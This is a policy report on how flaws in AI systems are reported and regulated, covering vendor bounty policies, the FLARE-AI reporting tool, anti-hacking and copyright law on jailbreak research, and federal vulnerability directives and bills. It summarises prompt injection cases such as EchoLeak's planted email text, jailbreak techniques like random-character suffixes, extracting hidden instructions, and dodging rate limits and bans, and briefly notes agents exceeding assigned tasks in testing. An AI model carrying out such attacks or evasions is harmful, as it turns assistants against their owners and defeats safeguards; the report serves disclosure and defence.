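Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for flaw-reporting policies from 264 AI vendors. They chose vendors from the market research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, because many companies that advertise AI use very little of it. For each vendor they checked the security.txt file (where websites can post a security contact), the main bounty platforms and search results. They found 168 policies or contact pages. In the 48 that mentioned AI weaknesses, they coded relevant passages by theme, and two researchers who separately coded the same 100 passages agreed closely.

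The other 96 vendors, 36 per cent of the total, had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities of any kind. About 40 per cent ran a bounty, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI issues anywhere. Companies that build models did better than the rest, with only 8 per cent lacking a channel, against 68 per cent of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms.

Piao and colleagues sort the vendors into three profiles, which divide further:

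| Profile | Vendors | What a researcher with an AI flaw finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proactive (46): active supporters | 9 | Encouragement, definitions and examples, often with a separate track for AI |
| Proactive: integrationists | 29 | AI products or attack types listed in the ordinary policy, with little explanation |
| Proactive: back channel | 8 | A form or address outside the main programme, with no reward |
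| Silent (115): own policy | 66 | A policy that does not mention AI |
| Silent: policy on a bounty platform | 49 | A category for AI flaws that the platform added, with no word from the vendor |
| Restrictive (103): refusal | 7 | A statement that AI reports are out of scope |
| Restrictive: no channel | 96 | Nothing |

Of the 46 proactive vendors, the nine active supporters really invite AI reports: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic, Hugging Face, Priceline, Mozilla, Atlassian and Skyscanner. Microsoft publishes a severity table for AI flaws, and Skyscanner supplies a sample query for testing its AI for bias. The integrationists, which include Amazon, Apple and NVIDIA, mostly add a line or two to an existing list. The back-channel group includes OpenAI and GitHub.

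Of the 33 bug bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 used the same scale as for other bugs, nine paid more than for most ordinary bugs of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor offered more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional bug.

Vendors whose policies do not mention AI flaws may still accept reports of them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, is one such vendor, and it has patched a flaw in which a prompt injection let an attacker run code. Piao and colleagues also could not examine private bounties or internal testing. The earliest AI entry they found in a policy dates from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Policies were also changing quickly. At least 20 vendors changed their terms on AI in 2024, and more than 15 did so in 2025 before the study's data ended in August. The share of vendors that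 mention AI has probably risen since.

Whether a company accepts a report depends heavily on the type of flaw. Among the policies that mentioned each type, all accepted reports of unauthorised actions or access to other people's data, nine out of ten accepted model theft through questioning, and ten out of 14 accepted prompt injection. Only three out of 11 accepted jailbreaks, and one out of seven accepted hallucinations. Ten policies accepted reports of harmful output and 12 did not. These numbers are small, but they match the CVE list, where prompt injections get records and jailbreaks mostly do not.

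### The argument that abuse is not a bug

Vendors gave several reasons for excluding AI issues. Eight wanted evidence of a real security impact, and seven said the behaviour was what they expected from the model. Five said outsiders' results could not be reproduced reliably, four accepted the risk as low, and two said they could not patch the problem. Google said that jailbreaks affect only the user's own session and that a complete fix may not be feasible. It also wrote that "abuse risks are often inherent to product features". OpenAI argued that model problems are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

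This argument has considerable merit. A model that can write a persuasive business email can also write a persuasive fraudulent one, and a developer cannot remove the second ability without damaging the first. Piao and colleagues compare the model to a spell-checker, which nobody expects to stop working when the user writes something abusive or false. Bounty programmes also pay on the assumption that each payment leads to a fix, but jailbreaks are seldom fully fixed.

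Whether vendors accept a report seems to depend on who is harmed, not on how hard the flaw is to fix. Prompt injection has no complete fix either, yet most policies that mention it accept reports of it. In a prompt injection, a stranger uses the assistant against its owner, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets what they asked for. One vendor makes this distinction explicit by accepting certain reports only when the model's output changes a victim's account or data. That test is sensible for a security team, whose job is to protect the company and its customers, but it does not cover people outside the conversation, such as whoever receives a fraudulent email.

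Anthropic's practice also counts against the argument that companies cannot offer bounties for jailbreaks because abuse is inherent to the product. The company expanded its bounty to cover ways around its models' safeguards because it believes the safeguards will improve with time and attention. Longpre and colleagues note that this programme was open only to invited researchers. Still, it suggests that a company can run a bounty for jailbreaks by limiting who takes part and which jailbreaks count.

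Piao and colleagues matched the vendors to 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41 per cent of the incidents, but only 5 per cent of vendors accepted reports of such problems as vulnerabilities. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because the database relies heavily on news coverage, which picks up misinformation but can miss security flaws that companies fix privately. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track these problems through dedicated channels and share enough data for outside researchers to study the harm. They do not conclude that vendors should include the problems in their bounties.

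The companies have a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it hardly justifies having no way to report one. Google makes this argument but still directs people to a separate programme for abuse reports. Outsiders, however, learn little about what happens to reports sent through such channels.

### When a flaw affects several companies

Many AI products run on another company's model, so a researcher who finds a flaw in one may not know which company is responsible. Piao and colleagues suggest that the product's maker should either forward the report or disclose which model it uses. Flaws that affect competing models are harder to handle, since Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with their rivals. A conscientious finder might want to tell a dozen organisations, and filling in their forms could take a day or more, according to Zhu, Ghosh and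 Longpre (2026) in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*.

An earlier paper by Longpre and others, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), proposed a remedy, and Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes its three parts. Researchers would use a standard report, modelled on those in software security, and follow good-faith rules such as not harming users. Companies would protect those researchers from lawsuits and punitive account bans. A Disclosure Coordination Center would keep a public record of known flaws and developers' responses, and would alert others whose systems might share a flaw. Reportable flaws would include hallucinations and racial bias in medical imaging as well as security problems, a much wider scope than that of most existing bounties.

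FLARE-AI, which went online as a demonstration in mid-2026, provides the standard report and some of the coordination. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems. Four were company forms (two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic and Google), and the others came from CERT/CC, CISA, MITRE's ATLAS project, Mozilla's bounty platform 0DIN, the OECD and three public databases of AI failures. The forms ranged from seven fields on OpenAI's bounty page to 53 for ATLAS. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and only two asked whether the flaw was already public, although recipients said they needed to know this to set priorities.

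A FLARE-AI report begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material?

Answering yes to the last question ends the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because possessing such material can be a crime, even as evidence. The other two answers sort the report into one of four types, from hazards to security incidents, and determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a reporter can fill in up to 30.

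The paper includes a sample report of an attack that recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, through the company's public interface. The report identifies the system, explains the method and how to reproduce the result, rates the severity as high, and notes that the finder plans to publish within 30 days. A CVE record has no standard place for some of this, such as the publication plan.

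Reporters can download the finished report and stop there, since FLARE-AI does not store it by default. If they want to send it, the software suggests recipients based on its content, such as the developer of a model named in the report, or CERT/CC for a security flaw. FLARE-AI is designed to send the report by email or through a direct connection to the recipients' systems. However, Zhu and colleagues acknowledged that when the demonstration opened, it delivered reports to only a few organisations that had agreed to take them.

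Longpre and colleagues tested prototypes of FLARE-AI with security researchers, who used them to report real flaws they had already found. Ambiguous terms confused the researchers, who also wanted an "unknown" option for details they could not supply, so the team changed the form. The tests are evidence that people can use FLARE-AI, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs. The paper leaves both questions to future work.

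Even if every recipient signs up, a shared form cannot change what each company accepts. A report of a universal jailbreak would reach OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together, but each would handle it under a different policy. Easier reporting also means more reports to read, and the researchers who tried FLARE-AI warned that near-duplicates could flood it. The most ambitious part of the 2025 proposal was showing the public whether developers had fixed flaws, which FLARE-AI cannot do because it keeps no central store. That role is still unfilled, and bills such as H.R. 9333 raise the question of whether the federal government should take it on.

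### Anti-hacking law

People who test AI systems face legal risk under two federal laws. The first, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what the owner has authorised, and it allows civil suits as well as prosecution. Testing a hosted chatbot means using the company's computers, and lawyers have long argued over whether breaking a service's terms of use can be an offence.

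The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research, CyberScoop reported. The policy binds federal prosecutors but does not prevent a company from suing. Tests for discrimination, inaccuracy or fake intimate images may not count as security research, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*. People who run these tests may therefore have the weakest legal protection, and they are also the least likely to find a company willing to take their reports.

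The other law is section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Researchers asked for an exemption for "trustworthiness" research on generative AI, meaning tests for output that is biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing. The Librarian refused in October 2024.

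The reasons for the refusal largely favoured the researchers. In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register concluded that the law probably did not apply to the methods they had described, after considering three kinds of barrier.

The first was the user account. A login controls access, so someone who broke into the login system could violate section 1201. But a banned researcher who opens a new account gives the system valid credentials, and most district courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even when the user lacks authorisation.

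Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, are not access controls under the law because they only require users to restrict their own requests. Researchers who slow their requests to stay under the limit are complying with it. The Register thought that changing internet addresses to avoid the limit was probably not circumvention either, though she had little evidence on this.

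Guardrails include filters on requests and answers, hidden instructions, and training that teaches a model to refuse. The Register reasoned that they do not work as a lock, because an almost endless variety of prompts will pass through them and produce an answer. As far as she could tell, the system processes a jailbreak prompt like any other. The method before her that came closest to traditional circumvention was adding seemingly random characters to a request, as in the 2023 study by Zou and colleagues. She doubted that even this bypassed a model's training any more than clever wording does.

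The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. It argued that using a jailbreak to extract a model's hidden instructions would be circumvention. It supported an exemption for this reason, and because academics had told it that the law was deterring their work. The Register wanted specific examples of research that section 1201 had stopped, and the petitioners had not provided any.

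If a company threatens a researcher under section 1201, the researcher can now cite the Copyright Office's reasoning, but this is weaker protection than an exemption because a court could prefer the other agency's view. The law still covers some techniques that the Register did not clear, such as breaking encryption for tests unrelated to security. An existing exemption for security research covers only devices that the researcher has lawfully acquired or has permission to test, so it is little help with a chatbot on a company's servers. The Register declined to reinterpret that exemption to cover biased output.

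The Librarian thought the copyright process "ill-suited" to such questions and urged Congress to consider them, according to the Federal Register (2024). The next round has begun. First comments on ten classes of proposed exemptions are due by 7 December 2026, and the new three-year period starts in October 2027, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026).

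### Bans, and promises not to sue

The Register's main conclusion was that the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control of their own platforms, regardless of copyright law. One research team left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of its main study of jailbreaks, partly because repeated failed attempts got the team's accounts suspended. The image generator Midjourney banned a researcher studying copied images. The researcher opened two more accounts and finished the study, but Midjourney banned those accounts too and kept the subscription fees.

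Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implicit threat of account bans discourages people from demonstrating safety flaws. The petitioners' evidence included an admission that protection from lawsuits would not prevent suspensions. A company can close an account without going to court, so a researcher needs a promise of continued access as well as a promise not to sue.

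Some companies offer one or both of these voluntarily. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI, against 18 per cent of those that did not. Who is protected depends on the clause's wording. IBM (2025) protects people who test in good faith for a "security flaw or vulnerability". That should cover someone who makes an assistant leak files, but it may not cover someone who measures whether a model treats applicants of different races differently.

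HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organisations, announced a standard clause in January to close this gap. Organisations that adopt its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems. HackerOne intends the clause to cover AI safety and unintended behaviour as well as conventional security. However, it applies only where an organisation adopts it, and each organisation can authorise testing only of its own systems. A researcher testing a product built on another company's model might therefore need the same promise from both companies.

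*What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviewed ten bills on advanced AI from seven states. Four are now law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills place duties on large developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. None creates an offence for researchers or gives them a safe harbour.

Disclose.io, which advocates for security researchers, is mainly concerned about people who use AI models for authorised security work. It worries that developers with a legal duty to guard against AI-assisted cyberattacks will refuse legitimate requests. A Michigan bill, for example, would require developers to plan for the risk of a cyberattack "assisted by a foundation model", whether or not the target's owner had agreed to a test. Disclose.io acknowledges that it is inferring this effect, since the bills apply to disasters with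 dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage, and AI companies were refusing such requests before the bills were drafted.

Connecticut comes closest to dealing with the problem. Its law defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond it, so a test the owner has approved is not one. That helps a security tester who uses Claude to examine a client's network with the client's consent. Someone who tests Claude itself against Anthropic's wishes would still depend on Anthropic's terms.

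## Federal orders that add AI to existing vulnerability management

The executive branch has mostly tried to fit AI flaws into its existing programmes. Since January 2025 it has issued a voluntary playbook for sharing information, an executive order, a plan for an information-sharing centre and new patching deadlines for federal agencies. The deadlines are the strictest of these measures, but CISA wrote them for software that can be patched, and many flaws in AI models have no patch.

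### What Executive Order 14306 required

President Trump signed Executive Order 14306 in June 2025, amending a cybersecurity order from the last days of the Biden administration. One paragraph gave the heads of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence community until 1 November 2025 to bring "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" into their agencies' existing processes for managing vulnerabilities (Federal Register, 2025). This included tracking and reporting incidents, and sharing "indicators of compromise" for AI systems.

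An indicator of compromise is a trace that an attack leaves, such as an internet address the attacker used or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Defenders load these traces into their tools to look for the same attack elsewhere. This works well enough if someone breaks into the server that holds a model, but after a prompt injection, the most useful trace may be the wording of the planted text, which the next attacker can easily change.

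The order does not define "AI software vulnerabilities". On a narrow reading, the phrase means bugs in the software around a model, such as the missing login check in Langflow. A broader reading would include prompt injection, because the model is part of the software. An agency that read it narrowly could comply with few changes, since its processes already covered ordinary bugs in any product.

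The instruction also does not apply to national security systems, although two of the three officials run many of them. The order did not require NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, to act on AI vulnerabilities. NIST's AI task was to help make datasets available for academic research on cyber defence.

The order did not require the three officials to publish what they had done, so it is hard to tell whether they met the deadline. CISA's handling of AI products is weak evidence either way. It used existing procedures both to add a Langflow vulnerability to the KEV catalog a month before the order and to assess EchoLeak, a prompt injection vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot, the month the order was issued.

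Agencies were still working out how to govern AI systems almost a year after the deadline. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* reports that in October 2026 Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced a working group on AI security governance, with members from the council of agencies' security chiefs. Duffy asked the group to think about how officials will make decisions with "super intelligence" (the administration's new official term for AI) and to develop a framework for governing such systems.

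### The CISA playbook and its legal protections

CISA had already set up a voluntary way for companies to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. It published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025, under the previous administration. CISA says the playbook gives guidance on sharing this information and explains what the agency does with it. The playbook is for partners in the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a CISA-led group of federal, industry and foreign organisations that others can apply to join.

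According to *CISA Guidebook Enables Cybersecurity Collaboration in AI Community* (Smith, 2025), about 150 AI specialists from government and industry contributed to the 33-page playbook, and CISA tested ideas for it in two tabletop exercises. A checklist covers what happened or what the weakness is, how the organisation detected it, and which AI systems and users it affects. Companies email their answers to CISA. In the playbook, CISA asks AI providers, developers and users to include this reporting in their existing cyber incident response plans.

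The main federal protection against lawsuits over sharing such information is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (often shortened to CISA 2015, though unrelated to the agency's name). It shields companies from liability and antitrust claims when they share threat indicators with the government or each other. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025 and then received a temporary extension, according to the Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*. The current extension lasts until 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

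Thirty-five trade associations have asked Congress to renew the cyber-threat sharing law for ten years through the annual defence bill. The House passed a version of the bill with the renewal in July, by 216 votes to 212, but the Senate had not passed its own version (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*). The associations argued that the law has become more urgent because advanced AI can find and exploit software flaws quickly. Their argument is about attackers using AI, and renewing the law would do little to clarify how it treats flaws in AI systems.

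The law protects the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures. A company can make a good case that a prompt injection that attackers are using is a threat indicator. The case is weaker for a jailbreak that does no damage to the company's systems, and weaker still for a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to an honest user. A cautious company might therefore share only the first kind of report.

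Companies have also lost some legal protection for discussing incidents as a group. The Department of Homeland Security used to convene industry through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, whose members had this protection. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, omits it, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC has an interest in the matter because it represents companies that would benefit from the protection. Still, the loss gives companies less reason to talk, and a voluntary system depends on their willingness to do so.

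### The AI Action Plan and its unfinished centre

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called on federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector through existing channels. It also called for a new AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). An ISAC is a hub where organisations in one sector, such as water, finance or health care, exchange warnings about attacks. The AI-ISAC would be the first to cover a technology instead of a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the work, with the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director.

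The centre could circulate warnings about flaws that the CVE list misses, because an ISAC does not have to give a flaw an identifier first. Cybersecurity Dive expected the centre to help companies warn each other about vulnerabilities in AI models and about AI-written phishing and malware.

In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, told reporters that a memo on how to set up the AI information-sharing centre was still "pre-decisional", with several options open and no timeline, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Officials were trying to balance government and industry leadership, avoid duplicating groups that companies might already have, and avoid a design so unpopular that the industry would set up its own centre.

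The federal centre does not appear to have launched by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. A private organisation is already using the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced a body that monitors physical, space, undersea and cyber threats as well as AI. This body is separate from the federal project, so a company trying to report an AI flaw to "the AI-ISAC" could easily contact the wrong one.

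The work on AI incidents that the plan requested has moved faster. NIST held a workshop in May 2026 and published the results in November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

### The deadlines in BOD 26-04

Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which CISA issued in June 2026, does not depend on voluntary cooperation. Its four questions, on internet exposure, KEV status, automation and the attacker's control, produce 16 combinations. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from a company that sells vulnerability-scanning tools, gives enough detail to show how the deadlines vary:

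| Exposed to the internet | In the KEV catalog | Attack can be automated | Attacker's control | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days, plus a check for intruders |
| Yes | No | Yes | Total | 3 days |
| No | Yes | No | Partial | 14 days |
| No | No | Yes | Partial | 60 days |
| No | No | No | Partial | Next scheduled major upgrade |

Tenable interprets the directive as giving agencies three days to fix any flaw in the catalog that gives an attacker total control, even on an internal machine. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* covers the three-day deadline only for cases in which all four answers point to danger.

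Few flaws should fall into the tier with the shortest deadline. When CISA tried the scheme at one large civilian agency, about 1 per cent of the vulnerabilities had a three-day deadline, and more than 60 per cent could wait for the next upgrade. A deadline lengthens if the agency takes the machine off the internet and shortens if CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog.

Agencies must check for intruders while they patch, because a patch does not remove an attacker who is already inside. According to Inside Privacy's summary of CISA's guidance, the timetable starts when the flaw enters the catalog. Within two hours, the agency decides whether the strictest tier applies. In the first day, it saves data that would be lost when a machine is switched off, and then installs the patch. By the end of the third day, it should have a written report on whether anyone got in.

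CISA used the three-day deadline in October 2026 for two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on up to 70 per cent of websites. The flaws let attackers run code on a web server without logging in. CISA added them to the catalog on 26 October and gave agencies until 29 October, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies*. A few days earlier, the security company CrowdStrike had reported seeing probing and failed attacks but no successful ones.

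A failed attack can be enough for a vulnerability to be listed in the catalog. Gregory (2024), writing for IBM, explains that an attempt to run code on a target counts as exploitation even if the target turns out not to be vulnerable. This rule would suit AI flaws well, because a prompt injection or jailbreak may fail many times before it works.

The full set of deadlines becomes binding on 7 December 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management*, calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Organisations in general are far slower than the deadlines require. Tenable cites a Verizon study in which organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the flaws in the catalog in 2025, and took a median of 43 days to do so.

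The directive is partly a response to AI. Smalley reports in *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week* that Andersen, by then CISA's acting director, presented it a week before it was issued as a way to carry out the President's new executive order on AI (14409). But the directive's four questions treat AI products like any other software.

### Flaws with no patch

BOD 26-04 can cover an AI flaw that has no patch, but only if the flaw has a CVE ID and agencies can do something else about it. Agencies look up CISA's answers by CVE ID, so they have none to apply to a flaw without one. Most jailbreaks have no CVE ID, so the directive doesn't cover them.

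CISA requires "a clear remediation action", as well as an ID and evidence of exploitation, before it adds a flaw to the KEV catalog, according to its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*. SecurityWeek reports that a workaround can count in place of a patch. Gregory notes that CISA does not add a flaw that has neither a mitigation nor a workaround.

Requiring a remediation makes sense for a list of things that agencies must repair. It also keeps an AI flaw that attackers are using, and that nobody knows how to contain, off the government's best-known warning list. Even if a CNA gave a universal jailbreak an ID, CISA would probably list it only if it judged that some safeguard worked well enough to count as a remediation.

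Wiley Rein concluded that CISA's guidance does not address vulnerabilities that have no patch. By default, agencies install the available patch, and those that would have severe difficulty doing so must contact CISA. CISA's advice on ordinary software suggests the cruder remedy of no longer using the product. ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* reports that during the PHP emergency, CISA told organisations that could not update to take their systems offline.

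Agencies could do something similar with an AI assistant, and would not always have to switch it off. If an assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection through incoming email, an agency could stop it from reading outside messages, or require a person's approval before it sends data anywhere. Either step would limit what an attacker could gain, though the model itself would remain just as susceptible to prompt injection.

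EchoLeak shows how the four questions might apply to such a flaw. CISA's analysts rated the method as automatable and its impact as total, with no known attacks. Microsoft had fixed the flaw before the record came out. If it had not, agencies would have had three days, according to Tenable's summary, if Copilot counted as exposed to the internet, and longer if it counted as internal.

An asset counts as exposed if someone can reach it from outside the agency's network through an internet address. An attacker using EchoLeak could attack Copilot without connecting to it, by putting text into something it would read, such as an email. An assistant can therefore count as internal even though anyone who knows an employee's email address can attack it. CISA could fix this in its guidance by treating an AI system as exposed if it reads material from outside the agency.

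The question about control is a bigger problem because, like CVSS, it doesn't cover harm outside the affected system. If a jailbreak gets an agency's chatbot to give instructions for a cyberattack, the chatbot still works as before, so under the directive the jailbreak looks like a minor flaw at most.

Many agencies use AI models as cloud services, so much of the work would fall to the provider. The rules FedRAMP is imposing on cloud providers are more flexible than the directive. A provider does not need to fully fix a flaw once it has mitigated it so that attackers can no longer automate an exploit or reach the flaw from the internet. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary.

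These rules could work for an assistant whose provider removes the access that an attacker needs. They would work less well for a filter that blocks most hostile prompts, because an attacker can automate retries. The consequences of ignoring the rules are also clearer than under the directive, as FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of services that do not follow them after 7 March 2027.

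### Whether ordinary processes can recognise an AI flaw

The strongest practical reason for using existing processes is that people who find flaws often cannot tell which kind they have. The Gemini CLI bug, for example, was an ordinary code injection that began with hostile text in a public bug report. Under separate programmes, the finder would have had to decide whether it was an AI flaw before reporting it, and the two programmes might have disagreed. A single channel lets specialists classify the flaw after it is reported.

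Agencies also have staff, scanning tools and contracts built around CVE IDs and CISA deadlines. Once a prompt injection has an ID, the directive applies to it without any new law or training programme. A new process would have to build that capacity from nothing, and it would compete with the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. Andersen's caution about the AI-ISAC reflects the same worry about duplication. CISA also built on an existing system for AI-discovered vulnerabilities. Its Gold Eagle clearinghouse feeds cases into VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*.

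These arguments depend on existing processes detecting AI flaws. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities discussed the closely related problem of AI incidents at NIST's workshop in May 2026. An agency that cannot detect an attack on its AI system will not learn about the flaw behind it. NIST's report on the workshop says ordinary incident-response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete" when organisations apply them to AI, as quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

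Tools that watch networks, computers and user accounts may not register a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, because the AI assistant is logged in properly and using files it has permission to open. Participants wanted AI systems to record more of their own reasoning and actions. Without such records, the forensic check in BOD 26-04 would be difficult to do on an AI assistant, since the evidence is in the text it read and what it did next.

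Workshop participants raised two other problems. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because a model's output varies. Isolating one infected computer, the usual way to contain a break-in, may not stop an AI agent with access to many services, so responders would also have to cancel its passwords and permissions. These are participants' views, not measurements of how often responses fail, but they are specific enough for agencies to test in an exercise.

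The Atlantic Council objects more broadly that the existing vulnerability institutions were not designed for the cloud infrastructure on which AI runs, and that cloud providers face little public accountability. Some of this would be true without AI, and the same criticism applies to hosted email.

In response, NIST plans to revise SP 800-61, its standard guide to incident response, to include one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. It may also update its guide to keeping logs. A separate document would offer voluntary principles for highly capable agents that go beyond their assigned task during training or testing.

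Two other NIST projects also adapt existing guidance to AI. The Cyber AI Profile, published as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's control overlays for AI adapt SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that federal agencies already follow. Both can help organisations include model weaknesses such as prompt injection and poisoned data in their routine risk assessments. But they are guidance on managing systems, and neither assigns identifiers to flaws or provides somewhere to report them.

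## Bills for a dedicated federal reporting programme

The guidance NIST is writing may help organisations manage AI flaws, but it does not provide a place to report them. Members of Congress have proposed one in three bills, none of which has become law: the Secure AI Act (S. 4230) and the AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9720), both from 2024, and the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act (H.R. 9333), from June 2026. All three rely on voluntary reports and give NIST the main role. The 2024 bills would have included AI vulnerabilities in the National Vulnerability Database (NVD) as far as possible. H.R. 9333 covers a much wider class of flaws and would let NIST build a new national database for them.

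| | S. 4230 (2024) | H.R. 9720 (2024) | H.R. 9333 (2026, as amended in committee) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it covers | Weaknesses that a third party could exploit | Weaknesses that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger | Any "artificial intelligence flaw", with or without malice or harm |
| NVD | NIST starts an update within 180 days | NIST starts an update, with no date | NIST may modify an existing database or build a new one |
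| CVE Program | CISA starts an update within 180 days | No provision | No provision |
| AI incidents | Public database within a year | Study of whether to track them | Study of whether to track them |
| Confidentiality | Some, for affected parties | None | None |
| Money | None specified | Work depends on Congress providing it | None specified |
| Latest status | Lapsed in January 2025 without a committee vote | Passed committee, lapsed in January 2025 | Passed committee 29-0, no House vote by mid-September 2026 |

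The annual defence bill for fiscal 2027 contains a separate proposal, for a reporting programme inside the Defense Department.

### From the NVD to a database of AI flaws

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced S. 4230 on 1 May 2024. They argued that attacks on AI systems often do not resemble ordinary software exploits and that the federal systems did not reflect this difference (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Tillis Introduce Legislation to Advance Security of Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem*, 2024).

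The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have given NIST 180 days to start adding AI vulnerabilities to the NVD, and CISA the same time to start adding them to the CVE Program, in each case "to the greatest extent practicable". Both agencies would also have had to identify AI vulnerabilities that did not suit their systems and design other procedures for them. NIST would have reviewed whether existing reporting standards could accommodate AI. If they could not, officials would have had to start updating the reporting processes, including CISA's order that federal agencies publish disclosure policies.

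S. 4230 defined an AI vulnerability as a weakness that a third party could use to subvert the system without authorisation, through techniques such as data poisoning or "abuse attacks". In early 2024, NIST had used "abuse attacks" to mean planting misleading material in a source that an AI system will read. This is close to what happened with EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. A jailbreak fits the definition less well, because the person who jailbreaks a chatbot is usually its user rather than a third party.

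S. 4230 would have required NIST and CISA to open a new public database of AI incidents within a year. Anyone could have reported confirmed or suspected incidents to it. NIST would have given each incident one identifier, separated security incidents from safety incidents, and decided which were serious enough to include. It would have prioritised incidents that involved AI systems in critical infrastructure or widely used AI systems, or that could have catastrophic effects.

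Warner's office said the database would also record near misses, and the bill's definition of an incident was broad enough to include them. It covered any event that increased a third party's ability to manipulate an AI system and so compromise its security. Under this definition, a researcher who published a new prompt injection technique would have caused an incident, even if nobody used it. The bill therefore did not clearly separate flaws from the harm they cause, although it had separate procedures for each.

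The bill also covered the supply chain for training data and an AI security centre at the NSA, where outside researchers could test companies' models with the companies' consent. The Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Representatives Deborah Ross (D), Don Beyer (D) and Jay Obernolte (R) introduced a narrower bill, the *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), on 20 September 2024. It kept the NVD update in almost the same words but dropped the matching instruction for the CVE Program. The omission was serious because the NVD takes its records from the CVE list, so NIST could not have added a jailbreak to the database in the ordinary way if every CVE Numbering Authority had refused to give it an ID.

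H.R. 9720 also dropped the incident database. Instead, NIST would have convened companies, academics, civil society groups and agencies to consider whether voluntary tracking of "substantial" incidents would be useful and worth its cost, and would have reported to Congress within three years. All of this depended on Congress providing the money, and the bill gave NIST no new enforcement powers.

Its definition of a vulnerability was wider than the Senate's, however, covering weaknesses that someone could exploit on purpose or that a situation could "accidentally trigger". That arguably includes a weakness that leads a chatbot to give a dangerous answer to an honest medical question, though the bill still used the term "security vulnerability".

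The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720 by voice vote five days after its introduction (CyberScoop, 2024). Obernolte promised to fight for time on the House floor, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). The last action listed in Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024) is the committee vote. Both H.R. 9720 and S. 4230 lapsed.
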